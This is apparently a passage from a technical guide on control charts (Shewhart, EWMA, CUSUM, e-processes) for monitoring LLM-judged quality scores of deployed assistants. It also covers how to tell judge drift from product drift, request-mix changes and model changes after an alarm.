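Many dashboards show the average of the last 100 scores and update it after every new one. Even with lines added at 0.82 ± 0.036, this chart behaves very differently from a mean chart. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a control chart as a running hypothesis test, with a new test for every new sample. On the rolling chart, however, consecutive points share 99 of their 100 scores, so their correlation is 0.99 and each point adds almost no new information.

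Overlap doesn't change the 0.27% chance that any single point falls outside the limits, but the dashboard makes 100 checks for every one on a Shewhart chart. For independent normal scores, the average wait for a false alarm drops from 37,000 scores (370 batches of 100) to about 4,700. The false alarms also come in clusters averaging about 13 points, because a group of unusually high or low scores stays in the window for a while. Someone watching the dashboard could easily mistake 13 consecutive points below the line for strong confirmation of a decline, even though they are nearly the same measurement repeated.

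Bzik (2024), writing for the standards organisation ASTM, lists using control charts frequently as one cause of unmanageable numbers of alarms. He notes that statisticians usually warn users about distributions but not about frequent use. Repeated checking also explains why the ordinary significance test in *Who Drifted* so often raised false alarms.

A rolling average can be charted if its limits are wide enough to allow for the extra checks. Three-sigma limits are too narrow because they are meant for separate batches. For a window of 100 updated after every score, limits of about 3.65 standard errors, or ±0.044, restore the average wait before a false alarm to 37,000 scores.

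Reading an unfinished batch causes a similar problem. Suppose the dashboard shows the average for the current hour so far, with limits for the 100 scores it expects by the end. After ten scores, the average has a 34% chance of being outside those limits even if nothing is wrong. Recalculating the limits after each score helps, but if the team checks the average after each of the 100 scores, the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 3.5%, roughly 13 times the intended rate.

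### A valid reading schedule

To keep the false alarm rate it calculated, a team needs to decide when to read the chart before it sees any scores:

1. Close each batch at a set time or after a set number of scores, and never because the latest average looks worrying.
2. Wait until the judge has rated every output in the batch. If long summaries take longer to rate, an early average will leave out many of them.
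3. Use each score in only one plotted point.
4. Compare the mean and standard deviation with the limits once, using the limits for the batch's actual size.

People can look at individual replies or a rolling average, as long as they don't treat a movement there as an alarm. If an hour is too long to wait, the team can plan smaller batches. Splitting 100 scores into four batches of 25 gives four chances of a false alarm instead of one, but a sudden fall of 0.12 would have a 98% chance of triggering an alarm once 25 scores have come in after the change. A team that needs to check after every score should use a test designed to be valid at every check.

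The schedule should also include a procedure for responding to alarms. Dismissing an alarm because a second sample from the same hour has a normal average makes real falls harder to detect. If a real fall has a 50% chance of triggering an alarm in each sample, requiring an alarm in both reduces the chance of detection to 25%. A second sample can be useful, but the team should combine it with the first and use limits calculated in advance for that two-stage procedure.

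## Detecting small and gradual changes

The mean chart is slow to detect small changes even when every assumption holds, because it judges each batch on its own. If the true mean moves by δ standard errors, the chance that a batch average falls outside the limits is

Φ(δ − 3) + Φ(−δ − 3)

and the average run length is 1 divided by that chance. For lasting shifts of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 standard errors, it comes to about 155, 44, 6.3 and 2 batches.

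The customer-service assistant's daily averages have a standard error of 2, so a fall from 72 to 70 is a shift of one standard error. With one batch a day, the chart takes 44 days on average to signal it. Half of such falls go undetected for more than 30 days, and one in ten for about 100 days or more. Averaging over ten days would give evidence of the fall much sooner, because a ten-day average has a standard error of 0.63 and a two-point fall is more than three times that.

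Scoring 100 replies a day instead of 25 would make the same fall equal to two standard errors and cut the wait to 6.3 days, but it would quadruple the judge's workload. Combining evidence from successive batches would require less scoring.

### Run rules and their price

Run rules add alarms for suspicious patterns inside the limits. The best-known set comes from a Western Electric handbook of 1956. Besides a single point outside the limits, it counts any of these as an alarm:

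- two of three successive points more than two standard errors from the centre, on the same side
- four of five successive points more than one standard error from the centre, on the same side
- eight successive points on the same side of the centre line

Each pattern is rare in a stable process, but together they are fairly common. Champ and Woodall (1987), in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, used a Markov chain, whose states record which patterns the latest points could still complete, to calculate the run lengths exactly. Checking for all the patterns cuts the average wait for a false alarm from 370 batches to about 92. (*New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) gives 94.75, citing a different author.) A team charting one batch a day would have a false alarm about every three months on average instead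 of about once a year, not counting those from the dispersion chart.

In return, the rules detect the two-point fall in about nine days. Allowing more false alarms makes any chart faster, but narrowing the ordinary limits until they also gave one false alarm every 92 batches would only cut the wait to 16 days, so the patterns themselves also speed up detection.

Klein, in *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart*, replaced the usual rule instead of adding to it. One of his charts signals when two successive points lie more than 1.78 standard errors from the centre on the same side. The other signals when two of three successive points lie beyond 1.93 standard errors. Both still average 370 batches between false alarms, and they detect a shift of one standard error in 26 and 23 batches respectively. But neither can signal a fault that lasts a single day, however large it is. Klein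 concedes that an EWMA chart detects small shifts faster than either.

### The EWMA chart

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots a running average in which older batches count progressively less:

EWMA today = λ × today's average + (1 − λ) × yesterday's EWMA

The first day uses the centre line as yesterday's value. With λ = 0.2, today's batch has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. Adding up the squares of these weights gives λ/(2 − λ), so the limits are

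μ ± L × (σ/√n) × √(λ/(2 − λ))

For λ = 0.2 the last factor is 1/3. Setting L to 2.938 gives one false alarm every 465 batches on average, and the assistant's limits become 72 ± 1.96. The exact limits are slightly narrower for the first few batches, before the weights have built up. These limits account for the overlap between successive points, unlike three-sigma limits on a rolling average.

### The CUSUM chart

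A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up how far each average falls below the centre line, after subtracting an allowance k:

C today = max(0, C yesterday + (μ − today's average) − k)

A CUSUM chart signals a fall when the sum C exceeds a threshold h, and a second sum detects rises in the same way. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that without the allowance and the reset at zero, the sum would wander further and further from zero even in a stable process.

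The best allowance is half the shift the team wants to detect. For normal averages, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between "the mean has fallen by δ" and "the mean is still μ" is proportional to

(μ − average) − δ/2

With k = δ/2, the sum is therefore a running total of the evidence for a fall of δ, which restarts from zero whenever the total favours no fall. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that no chart with the same average time to a false alarm detects a shift of that size sooner. The Shewhart chart is a special case with an allowance of three standard errors and a threshold of zero, so it is optimal for shifts of six standard errors.

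To detect a two-point fall, the assistant's team would set k at 1 point. A threshold of 10 points, or five standard errors, again gives one false alarm every 465 batches. For other thresholds, the average wait for a false alarm from one of the two sums is approximately

(e^b − b − 1)/(2k²), where b = 2k(h + 1.166)

with k and h in standard errors. Running both sums halves the wait. A team that only wants to detect falls can run one sum with a threshold of 4.1 standard errors. It then has one false alarm every 370 batches and detects the two-point fall in about 8.5 days.

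After a repair, the team can start the sums at half the threshold instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average wait to detect a shift of one standard error from 10.4 batches to 6.4, while the average wait for a false alarm drops only from 465 to 430.

### Twelve days on both charts

The table shows both charts applied to the same daily averages. The averages are simulated values from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, rescaled to match the assistant and flipped so that the mean falls instead of rising. The true mean is 72 for the first seven days and about 69.4 from day 8.

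| Day | Daily average | EWMA (alarm below 70.04) | CUSUM (alarm above 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 | 72.78 | 0 |
| 2 | 69.5 | 72.12 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 71.5 | 72.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 67.7 | 71.14 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 73.9 | 71.69 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 72.1 | 71.77 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 71.0 | 71.62 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 68.1 | 70.91 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 68.2 | 70.37 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 68.3 | 69.96 | 8.7 |
| 11 | 69.7 | 69.91 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 69.1 | 69.75 | 11.9 |

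Every daily average is within the mean chart's limits of 66 and 78. The EWMA signals on day 10. The CUSUM equals its threshold on day 11 and exceeds it on day 12. Western Electric's four-of-five rule would have signalled on day 11. The order of these signals is mostly due to chance, because the EWMA and the CUSUM detect a shift of one standard error equally fast on average.

The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change. Bourazas estimates it as the day after the sum was last at zero. Here that is day 2, which is six days too early.

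### Run lengths compared

The table gives the average number of batches until an alarm. The figures for the two-of-three rule come from Klein, and the rest come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

| Lasting shift in standard errors | Mean chart | Klein's two-of-three rule | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 101 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 23 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
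| 2 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The EWMA and the CUSUM detect a shift of one standard error about four times as fast as the mean chart, with fewer false alarms. They are nearly as fast as the full set of run rules, which gives five times as many false alarms. Run rules are therefore hard to recommend when software draws the charts. Adding them to an EWMA doesn't help either. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) found that a standard EWMA with λ = 0.1 detected every shift faster than one that signals only after two successive points beyond its limits.

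EWMA and CUSUM charts have a smaller advantage over the mean chart when quality declines gradually, because a steady decline soon becomes large enough for any chart to detect. If the assistant's true mean falls by 0.1 points a day, the mean chart takes about 30 days on average to signal, and an EWMA or CUSUM chart takes roughly three weeks.

### Scores that break the assumptions

An EWMA averages over several batches, so it should tolerate non-normal scores fairly well. *Distribution-free exponentially weighted moving average control charts for monitoring unknown location* quotes a textbook that calls it "almost a perfectly nonparametric" procedure. But in *Robustness of the EWMA control chart for individual observations*, Human, Kritzinger and Chakraborti (2011) warned against overusing the EWMA because its false alarm rate could be wrong for some non-normal data, including distributions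 with two peaks and normal data contaminated with outliers.

Skewed scores also cause more false alarms on a CUSUM chart, but fewer than on a Shewhart chart of individual scores. In a simulation by the software company SigmaXL, a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6 shortened the CUSUM's average wait for a false alarm from 370 observations to about 161. A Shewhart chart of individual exponential scores, which have the same skewness and kurtosis, would give a false alarm about every 55 observations.

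Those tests used individual measurements, but batches of 25 greatly reduce the problem. For the coding assistant with exponential shortfalls, a rough calculation suggests that the average wait for a false alarm falls by less than a fifth on the CUSUM and from 370 batches to 220 on the mean chart. Non-normal scores are therefore not a good reason to prefer the mean chart. A team that runs only one of the two sums should still check its false alarm rate by simulation, because *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) found that skewness could make the wait either much too short or much too long.

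Correlation between batches is a more serious problem. In Bourazas's example, a one-sided CUSUM is designed for 200 observations between false alarms, but the actual number is 38 when the autocorrelation is 0.5 and 743 when it is −0.5. A chance run of low days can trigger the same alarm as a lasting fall.

When batches are correlated, the mean chart is safer than the CUSUM if its limits match the true spread of the batch averages. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that if each batch has at most a chance α of a false alarm, the average wait for one is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2 batches, however the batches depend on one another. With α = 0.0027 that is 186 batches, half the usual figure. The bound follows because the chance of any false alarm in the first m batches is at most mα, and the average wait is the sum of the chances of having had no alarm before each successive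 batch. The CUSUM has no such bound, because its chance of an alarm on any batch depends on the correlation.

The usual remedy for correlated averages is to apply the CUSUM to residuals, although residuals respond weakly to a lasting fall. If the correlation is weak, it is simpler to use an EWMA of the original averages with limits adjusted for the correlation.

Changes in spread cause false alarms too. *A nonparametric control chart based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* (2008) reports that raising the variance of normal scores from 1 to 1.1 cut an EWMA's average wait for a false alarm from 500 to 215. That drop is about what a 10% rise in the standard deviation would produce, and the same rise would cut a Shewhart chart's wait from 500 to about 200. Both charts have this weakness, so a team still needs to read the dispersion chart first.

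An error in the centre line harms a CUSUM more than it harms the mean chart, because the CUSUM adds the error to its sum every day. After a baseline of 30 batches, the typical error shortens the CUSUM's average wait before a false alarm from 465 batches to about 215.

### When the Shewhart chart is still better

The mean chart is better than the EWMA at detecting large, brief faults. Suppose a bad deployment lowers every reply's score by eight points for one day. The mean chart has an 84% chance of signalling that day. The EWMA has only about a 30% chance, because it gives the bad day a weight of 20%, and the effect shrinks as normal days follow.

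Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common advice to run a Shewhart chart alongside an EWMA or a CUSUM. With the standard limits on both charts, false alarms would occur as often as every 206 batches. If the team widens the mean chart's limits to 3.5 standard errors, the mean chart and the CUSUM together average at least 380 batches between false alarms. The mean chart still has a 69% chance of catching the one-day fault.

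A team that wants only one chart for the mean can use an EWMA with λ = 0.4. With 370 batches between false alarms, it detects a shift of one standard error in 12.7 batches and a shift of three standard errors in just under two batches. It has about a 60% chance of catching the one-day fault. This is a reasonable compromise, but two charts make it easier to see whether a problem was sudden or gradual.

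### E-processes

Even a good CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm. If false alarms occur every 465 days on average, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 54%. An e-process can limit the total probability of a false alarm over an unlimited period, even if the team checks it after every score.

An e-process works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has got worse. Put the assistant's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the baseline mean is 0.72. Start with a stake of 1, and after each score multiply it by

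1 + b(0.72 − score)

where b, the size of the bet, is between 0 and about 3.5. Low scores increase the stake and high scores reduce it. If the true mean is still at least 0.72, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected stake never exceeds 1, whenever the team decides to stop. The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would expect to finish with more than 1. An alarm at 20 thus has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

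This guarantee requires a correct baseline mean and scores with known upper and lower bounds, but not normally distributed scores, batches of equal size or a constant spread. It also assumes that, while nothing has changed, the expected value of each score is at least 0.72 whatever the earlier scores were. Correlation within a day can violate this assumption, because several low scores in the morning may mean that the afternoon's scores will be low too. Betting once a day on the daily average avoids that problem if the days are independent, but loses the advantage of checking after every score.

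The detection delay depends on when the change happens. If the two-point fall is present from the start, then with a bet of about 1.9, the logarithm of the stake grows by 0.019 per score on average. The stake reaches 20 after about 156 scores, or six days. If the fall begins after 100 normal days, losing bets have already reduced the stake to almost nothing, and recovery takes about another 100 days.

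The team can avoid most of this loss by dividing the initial stake among separate bets that start on different days. Suppose the bet starting on day j gets a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), so that the shares add to 1. The 5% guarantee still holds, and a two-point fall on day 100 takes about 25 days to detect. But later bets start with smaller shares, so the monitor takes longer to detect a change the longer it has been running.

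Alternatively, the team can start a new bet with a full stake of 1 each day and raise an alarm when the total reaches 370. This version no longer limits the total false alarm probability, but it guarantees an average of at least 370 days before a false alarm. It detects the two-point fall in about 12 days, compared with 8.5 for the one-sided CUSUM. The extra three or four days may be acceptable to a team that doubts the normality assumption.

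Xie considers methods that stay valid at every check a natural fit for language models, because people query them repeatedly and use the outputs selectively. The evidence from actual language models is less encouraging. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared e-process monitors with a single fixed threshold for catching wrong or harmful outputs while a model was still writing. On maths problems, the e-process monitors caught more wrong solutions, but much later than the threshold, which raised its alarms about halfway through the solution.

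One e-process monitor also exceeded its guaranteed false alarm rate at two strict settings when a weaker model, Mistral-7B, wrote the solutions. These monitors had to estimate the distribution of scores from calibration data, so estimation errors may explain the failure. The experiment tested individual answers, which end after a limited number of steps, so it provides little evidence about the delay in detecting drift over weeks. The same method can also monitor a judge that repeatedly re-scores an anchor set.

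### Fixed and moving baselines

All these charts measure departures from a baseline, and those that accumulate departures over time are especially sensitive to an outdated baseline. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline will eventually signal any lasting change larger than its allowance, including an improvement.

Helm and colleagues simulated agents that needed to learn because the correct answers to some questions changed over time. The agents' ordinary learning set off alarms under fixed limits but not under moving ones. Agents that could not replace old answers in their memories fell to about 20% accuracy on those questions, no better than chance.

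But a moving baseline also drops older data, so slow harmful change can become part of the baseline. Helm and colleagues prove that once the whole window of reference data comes from after a lasting shift, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate. Suppose the assistant's centre line is the average of the previous 30 days. After a sudden two-point fall, the mean chart has only about one chance in four of signalling within 30 days, and after that it can no longer detect the fall. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same limitation, although it retains some of the evidence it gathered while the baseline was catching up.

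Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate change and detect all harmful change. That may be true of the statistic they charted, which measured how much the agents' behaviour had changed but not whether it had improved. The problem is less severe for quality scores, because a higher score indicates a better answer. If the assistant starts giving better answers, a chart with a fixed baseline produces alarms above the upper limit, and the team can check whether the improvement is real before changing the limits.

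For most deployed models, a fixed baseline with occasional deliberate updates is the better choice. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend regularly comparing the baseline with recent data that raised no alarm, and suggest that more frequent false alarms could prompt this review. They say people who know the process have to decide which changes to correct and which to include in a new baseline. If the assistant's owners release a new version, they can collect a new baseline for it, but they should keep the old centre line on the chart so that a series of small declines across versions stays visible.

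## Finding out what changed after an alarm

The cause of an alarm could be the data, the judge, the customers' requests or the model. A team should check them in that order, because each check relies on the ones before it. Comparing task types is pointless if the judge has changed, as is testing the judge if the software misreads its ratings.

| Check | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| Data and logging | Counts at each step, and the judge's raw replies |
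| Judge | The current judge's scores for stored outputs, compared with its earlier scores for the same outputs |
| Mix of requests | The average score within each task type, reweighted to the baseline shares |
| Model and serving software | Replies from the old and new versions to the same requests, scored by the same judge |

Sometimes all four checks will find nothing, and the alarm may be false. With one batch of 25 normally distributed scores a day, the paired charts give about two false alarms a year. If a recent release is clearly the most likely cause and is harming customers, the team should roll it back first, but keep its outputs so that it can still run the checks.

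### Data and logging faults

The quickest check is to compare counts. The number of replies the team sampled should match the number of ratings the judge returned and the number that reached the chart.

A single unreadable rating can cause an alarm. Suppose the customer-service assistant's monitoring software cannot find a number in one of the judge's replies and records a zero. In a batch of 25, that zero raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 17, well above the upper limit of 14.2, but lowers the average by only about three points. A disastrous answer to one customer would look the same on the charts. If the judge's raw reply was stored, reading it takes a minute and shows which of the two happened.

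In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But their program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and they had not stored the raw replies, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate. They recommend logging raw outputs, whether the program could read each one, and the number of valid scores.

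Some scores may not belong on the chart. Zwetsloot and colleagues give the example of social media monitoring, where analysts have to separate real posts from those written by bots. For an assistant, the equivalent might be traffic from an engineer's load test. After removing such scores, the team can recalculate the affected points and keep the same control limits.

### Testing the judge

To test the judge, the team has it re-score the anchor set, the stored outputs with human labels. These outputs never change, so a worse product cannot lower their scores. The team compares each new score with the judge's earlier score for the same output to see whether the judge has changed, and with the human label to see whether it has moved closer to people's ratings or further away.

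A judge model's scores can change a lot between versions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, or 13% of the scale. Replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125 points. On a control chart, either change would have looked like a large shift in the students' writing.

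Sunkavalli simulated a paired check that compared the old and new versions' scores for the same 20 essays, averaging three scores per essay from each version. It detected four of the five version changes, each with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

Checking whether the judge still agrees with people about which outputs are better is a poor way to detect a shift in its scoring. If every score rises or falls by the same amount, the points on the x-bar chart move but the correlation with human scores does not change. The 12 judges' correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

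The audit covered only essays, and Sunkavalli added the test of the paired check only after registering the study's main hypotheses. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so some of the shifts may have come from its software rather than the models. The difference matters little for monitoring, since either kind of change moves the chart.

The number of anchors a team needs depends on how much the judge's score for one output varies between ratings. For a 90% chance of detecting a shift with an ordinary 5% test, it is roughly

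10.5 × (standard deviation of the paired differences / shift)²

If the assistant's paired differences have a standard deviation of five points, detecting a two-point shift takes about 66 anchors.

The result also helps to measure how much of a decline comes from a change in the judge. Suppose the assistant's average over a week of 175 ratings is seven points below the baseline, and the judge now scores 66 anchors three points lower than before. The change in the judge then accounts for about three points of the decline. The team still has to explain the other four, which have a standard error of about one.

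Anchors cannot detect every problem with a judge, because an unchanged judge may overrate a new style of reply, such as longer answers, that is missing from the anchor set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes collecting a small sample of trusted labels for each new system or time period and testing whether the judge's average error is still zero. In its experiments, a correction fitted to one system's outputs also worked for three similar systems but overestimated the scores of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment does not show how well the judge tracked human opinion. The idea is still sound, and a team that has ruled out all other causes should have people label some recent replies.

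### Telling judge drift from product drift automatically

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) tested a monitor that checks the product and the judge at the same time. One test looks for a fall in the scores of new outputs. After every fifth output, the judge also re-scores one of 200 anchors, and a second test looks for any change in the average gap between its scores and the human labels. Both tests are e-processes, and a simple rule combines them:

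- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor test raises an alarm before the product test, or within 300 outputs after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the product test raises an alarm and the anchor test does not do so within 300 outputs, the verdict is "system".

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge lowers the scores of new outputs too, and the product test may react first.

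Li ran the monitor on streams of 1,200 rated chatbot replies and introduced a change after the first 300. When a newer Gemini model silently replaced the judge, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in 60 of 60 runs. This case was easy because the new judge was more lenient and the product test checked only for drops in score. A harder case was a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor attributed this change correctly in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten.

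Li repeated the experiments on summaries with the same settings. The monitor detected the lenient judge in 50 of 60 runs. It correctly identified the stricter prompt as the cause every time, because the prompt had a larger effect on summaries.

The ordinary significance test that raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams was a rolling z-test on these same anchor scores, a method Li describes as standard industry practice. The e-process raised a false alarm on only 3% of the same streams. A team that tested its anchors weekly at the usual 5% level would also be likely to get false alarms, with about a 93% chance of at least one in a year if the tests were independent.

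The monitor also needs enough anchors. With only 50, re-scored one at a time after every 20 outputs, it blamed the product for an artificial judge change in 48 of 60 runs. The product test had reacted to the stricter judge long before the anchor test did. (The waiting period in this experiment was only 50 outputs.)

The headline results are weaker than they look, for several reasons. The 60 runs replayed one version change on different random streams, so they are little evidence of how often the monitor would catch other changes. Li created the semi-synthetic product declines by replacing replies on one topic with replies that the main judge had rated poorly and a cheaper judge had rated well. A real decline could look quite different. The monitor also pools all its anchors, so it is less sensitive to a judge that changes only on, say, questions about code. Human labels go out of date if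 the company's idea of a good answer changes.

The most important limitation is that the rule's intended verdict is "judge" even when the product has changed too. Both changed in half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt. As a result, 53 runs were counted as correct because the monitor identified the changed judge, although it did not report a real decline in the product. After a "judge" verdict, a team should fix the measurement and then check the product again.

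For a small deployment, re-scoring many anchors at once after an alarm is more practical than scoring a few each day. Li's monitor typically needed about 500 outputs, and so about 100 anchor scores, to detect the lenient judge. That would take 20 days at 25 outputs a day, whereas a judge can re-score 100 anchors in minutes. Some regular checking is still necessary, because if the judge becomes more lenient while the product gets worse, the chart can stay flat without an alarm.

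### Repairing the chart after a judge change

The right repair depends on how the judge has changed. Zhang and Yang distinguish three cases:

- If all scores have shifted but their order is the same, a team can correct them with a formula.
- If the order has changed, no formula can recover the old scores, so the team has to re-score the outputs.
- If the judge now gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it.

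A single correction can be badly wrong in the second case. When Zhang and Yang replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, the new judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak research proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. If an assistant's judge changed like this, the correct adjustment would depend on the quality of the replies, which is what the chart is meant to measure.

Anchors may also give the wrong size for a shift. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on Zhang and Yang's anchors but only 0.11 stricter on a wider pool of proposals. For GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. Some anchors were deliberately clean or flawed examples, so a team would probably do better to draw its own anchors from ordinary traffic.

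The safest repair is to have the new judge re-score all 750 stored outputs from the original baseline and to calculate new limits for both charts from those scores. This requires no correction formula. The new limits use the new judge's scale but still describe the product's quality at baseline. Recalculating them from recent outputs instead would hide any real decline since then.

### Separating harder requests from worse replies

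If the judge has not changed, the team can check whether customers are asking for different things. It averages the scores within each task type, then combines those averages using the baseline shares:

reweighted average = Σ (baseline share of type × current average for that type)

The table applies this to the assistant's billing and technical questions in three possible weeks.

| Week | Technical share | Billing average | Technical average | Ordinary average | Reweighted average |
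|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 80 | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| A | 80% | 80 | 64 | 67.2 | 72 |
| B | 80% | 80 | 60 | 64 | 70 |
| C | 20% | 80 | 54 | 74.8 | 67 |

In week A, only the mix changed. In week B, technical replies also got worse, and the average reweighted to the usual mix fell two points. Customers experienced a larger decline that week, 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, because more of them asked technical questions. In week C, the ordinary average rose even though technical replies got ten points worse.

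The reweighted average needs its own standard error, which is

√(Σ share² × variance within type / number of scores of that type)

The standard deviation within each type is 6. With week B's 35 billing ratings and 140 technical ratings, the standard error of the reweighted mean is 0.57, so the two-point decline is clear. On a single day with five billing replies and 20 technical ones, the standard error is 1.5, and the same decline could easily be chance. Reweighting is impossible if a task type has no replies.

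Hospitals have long had the same problem, because some treat sicker patients than others. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, healthcare analysts commonly fit a risk adjustment model, then monitor the variation the model does not explain.

Reweighting corrects only for the categories a team has chosen. If technical questions become harder, the technical average falls even though the assistant is no worse. The fixed prompt set is a useful second check because its questions stay the same. The categories should also depend only on the customer's request. Reweighting by conversation length could hide a real fault, because a worse assistant may need more turns to solve a problem. If a language model sorts the requests into categories, a new version of that model can change each category's share even when the requests have not changed.

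### Finding a change in the model or its software

The most convincing evidence that a model has become worse comes from sending the same stored requests to the old and new versions and having one judge score both sets of replies in random order. A change in the judge or the mix of requests then can't explain a difference in scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, 84 replies from each version give a 90% chance of detecting a five-point decline. Fewer replies are enough if requests that get low-scoring replies from one version tend to get them from the other.

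The old version may no longer be available. During Sunkavalli's audit, a provider withdrew access to one of the judges, and the same can happen to the model behind a product. A team then has to rely on stored results from its fixed prompt set and on signs that the provider changed something.

Log probabilities are the most sensitive of these signs. In laboratory tests, Chauvin and colleagues' method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the working endpoints they tried on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes an alternative that needs only the output text. This method finds prompts whose outputs can change greatly after even a tiny change to the model, then compares those outputs over time.

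Such changes can be harmless. One that Chauvin and colleagues flagged was probably a superficial change to how the provider converted the model's output into text. Their method also cannot distinguish a new model from new serving software. In either case, an API customer's usual remedy is to complain to the provider or switch to another.

These checks also bypass the company's own system prompt, document search and other software. If the endpoint looks unchanged but the full product scores worse on the fixed prompt set, the company's own software is the more likely cause. Willison, summarising Anthropic's postmortem, noted that the three faults behind the 2026 Claude Code complaints were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff missed the faults partly because they were using different builds from customers. A team should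 therefore run its comparison on the exact version that customers use.

A dated log of every change makes the search much easier. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. If scores fall when a logged change starts and recover when it ends, that is strong evidence that the change caused the fall. The instruction to write shorter replies, for example, was in place only from 16 to 20 April. It caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing each change separately might have missed the problem.

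Records of what the model did can also help. InfoQ describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The postmortem did not confirm all of her claims, but such counts can be made without a judge and can show which part of the model's behaviour to investigate.

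### When to revise the limits

Most alarms don't justify changing the limits. If the product has got worse, the limits should stay where they are, so that points keep falling outside them until somebody fixes the problem. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend updating the estimates only if the process appears stable, and see no need to update them for a difference too small to matter in practice.

| Finding | What to do with the limits |
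|---|---|
| No cause found | Keep them, and record the alarm as unexplained |
| Data or logging fault | Keep them, and correct the affected points |
| Changed judge | Recalculate them from the original baseline outputs, scored by the new judge |
| Temporary change in the mix | Keep them, and use the reweighted average until the mix returns to normal |
| Permanent change in the mix | Recalculate them from the baseline scores for each task type and the new shares |
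| Worse model or software | Keep them until the product recovers |
| New model that the company has decided to keep | Collect a new baseline, and keep the old centre line on the chart |

If the technical share stays at 80% after week B, the new centre line should be 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 64 = 67.2, and the new standard deviation should be √(6² + 0.2 × 0.8 × 16²), or about 8.8. With batches of 25, the mean chart's limits are 67.2 ± 5.3. Week B's average of 64 is below this centre line, so the decline is still visible. If the team had used recent scores as the new baseline, the centre line would have been 64 and the chart would no longer have shown the decline.

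For these calculations, the team has to store the baseline requests and outputs, not just their scores. For each batch, it should also record the versions of the model, the judge and their prompts, the number of valid scores, and the share of each task type.

Each revision of the limits needs its own entry, with the reason, the evidence and the name of whoever approved it. The entry should also divide the movement of the centre line into the parts due to the judge, the mix and the quality of the replies. Here is an example for the assistant:

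| Date | Reason for revision | New centre line | Judge | Mix | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | First baseline | 72.0 | | | |
| March | Stricter judge | 69.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| June | More technical questions | 64.2 | 0 | −4.8 | 0 |
| September | Cheaper model, accepted by the company | 63.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |

The September figure comes from comparing the two models on the same requests. Over the year the centre line has fallen by 8.8 points, but only one of those points is a decline in quality. If the company decided in January that it could accept a total decline of two points, it can accept only one more, however many times the team has recalculated the limits.
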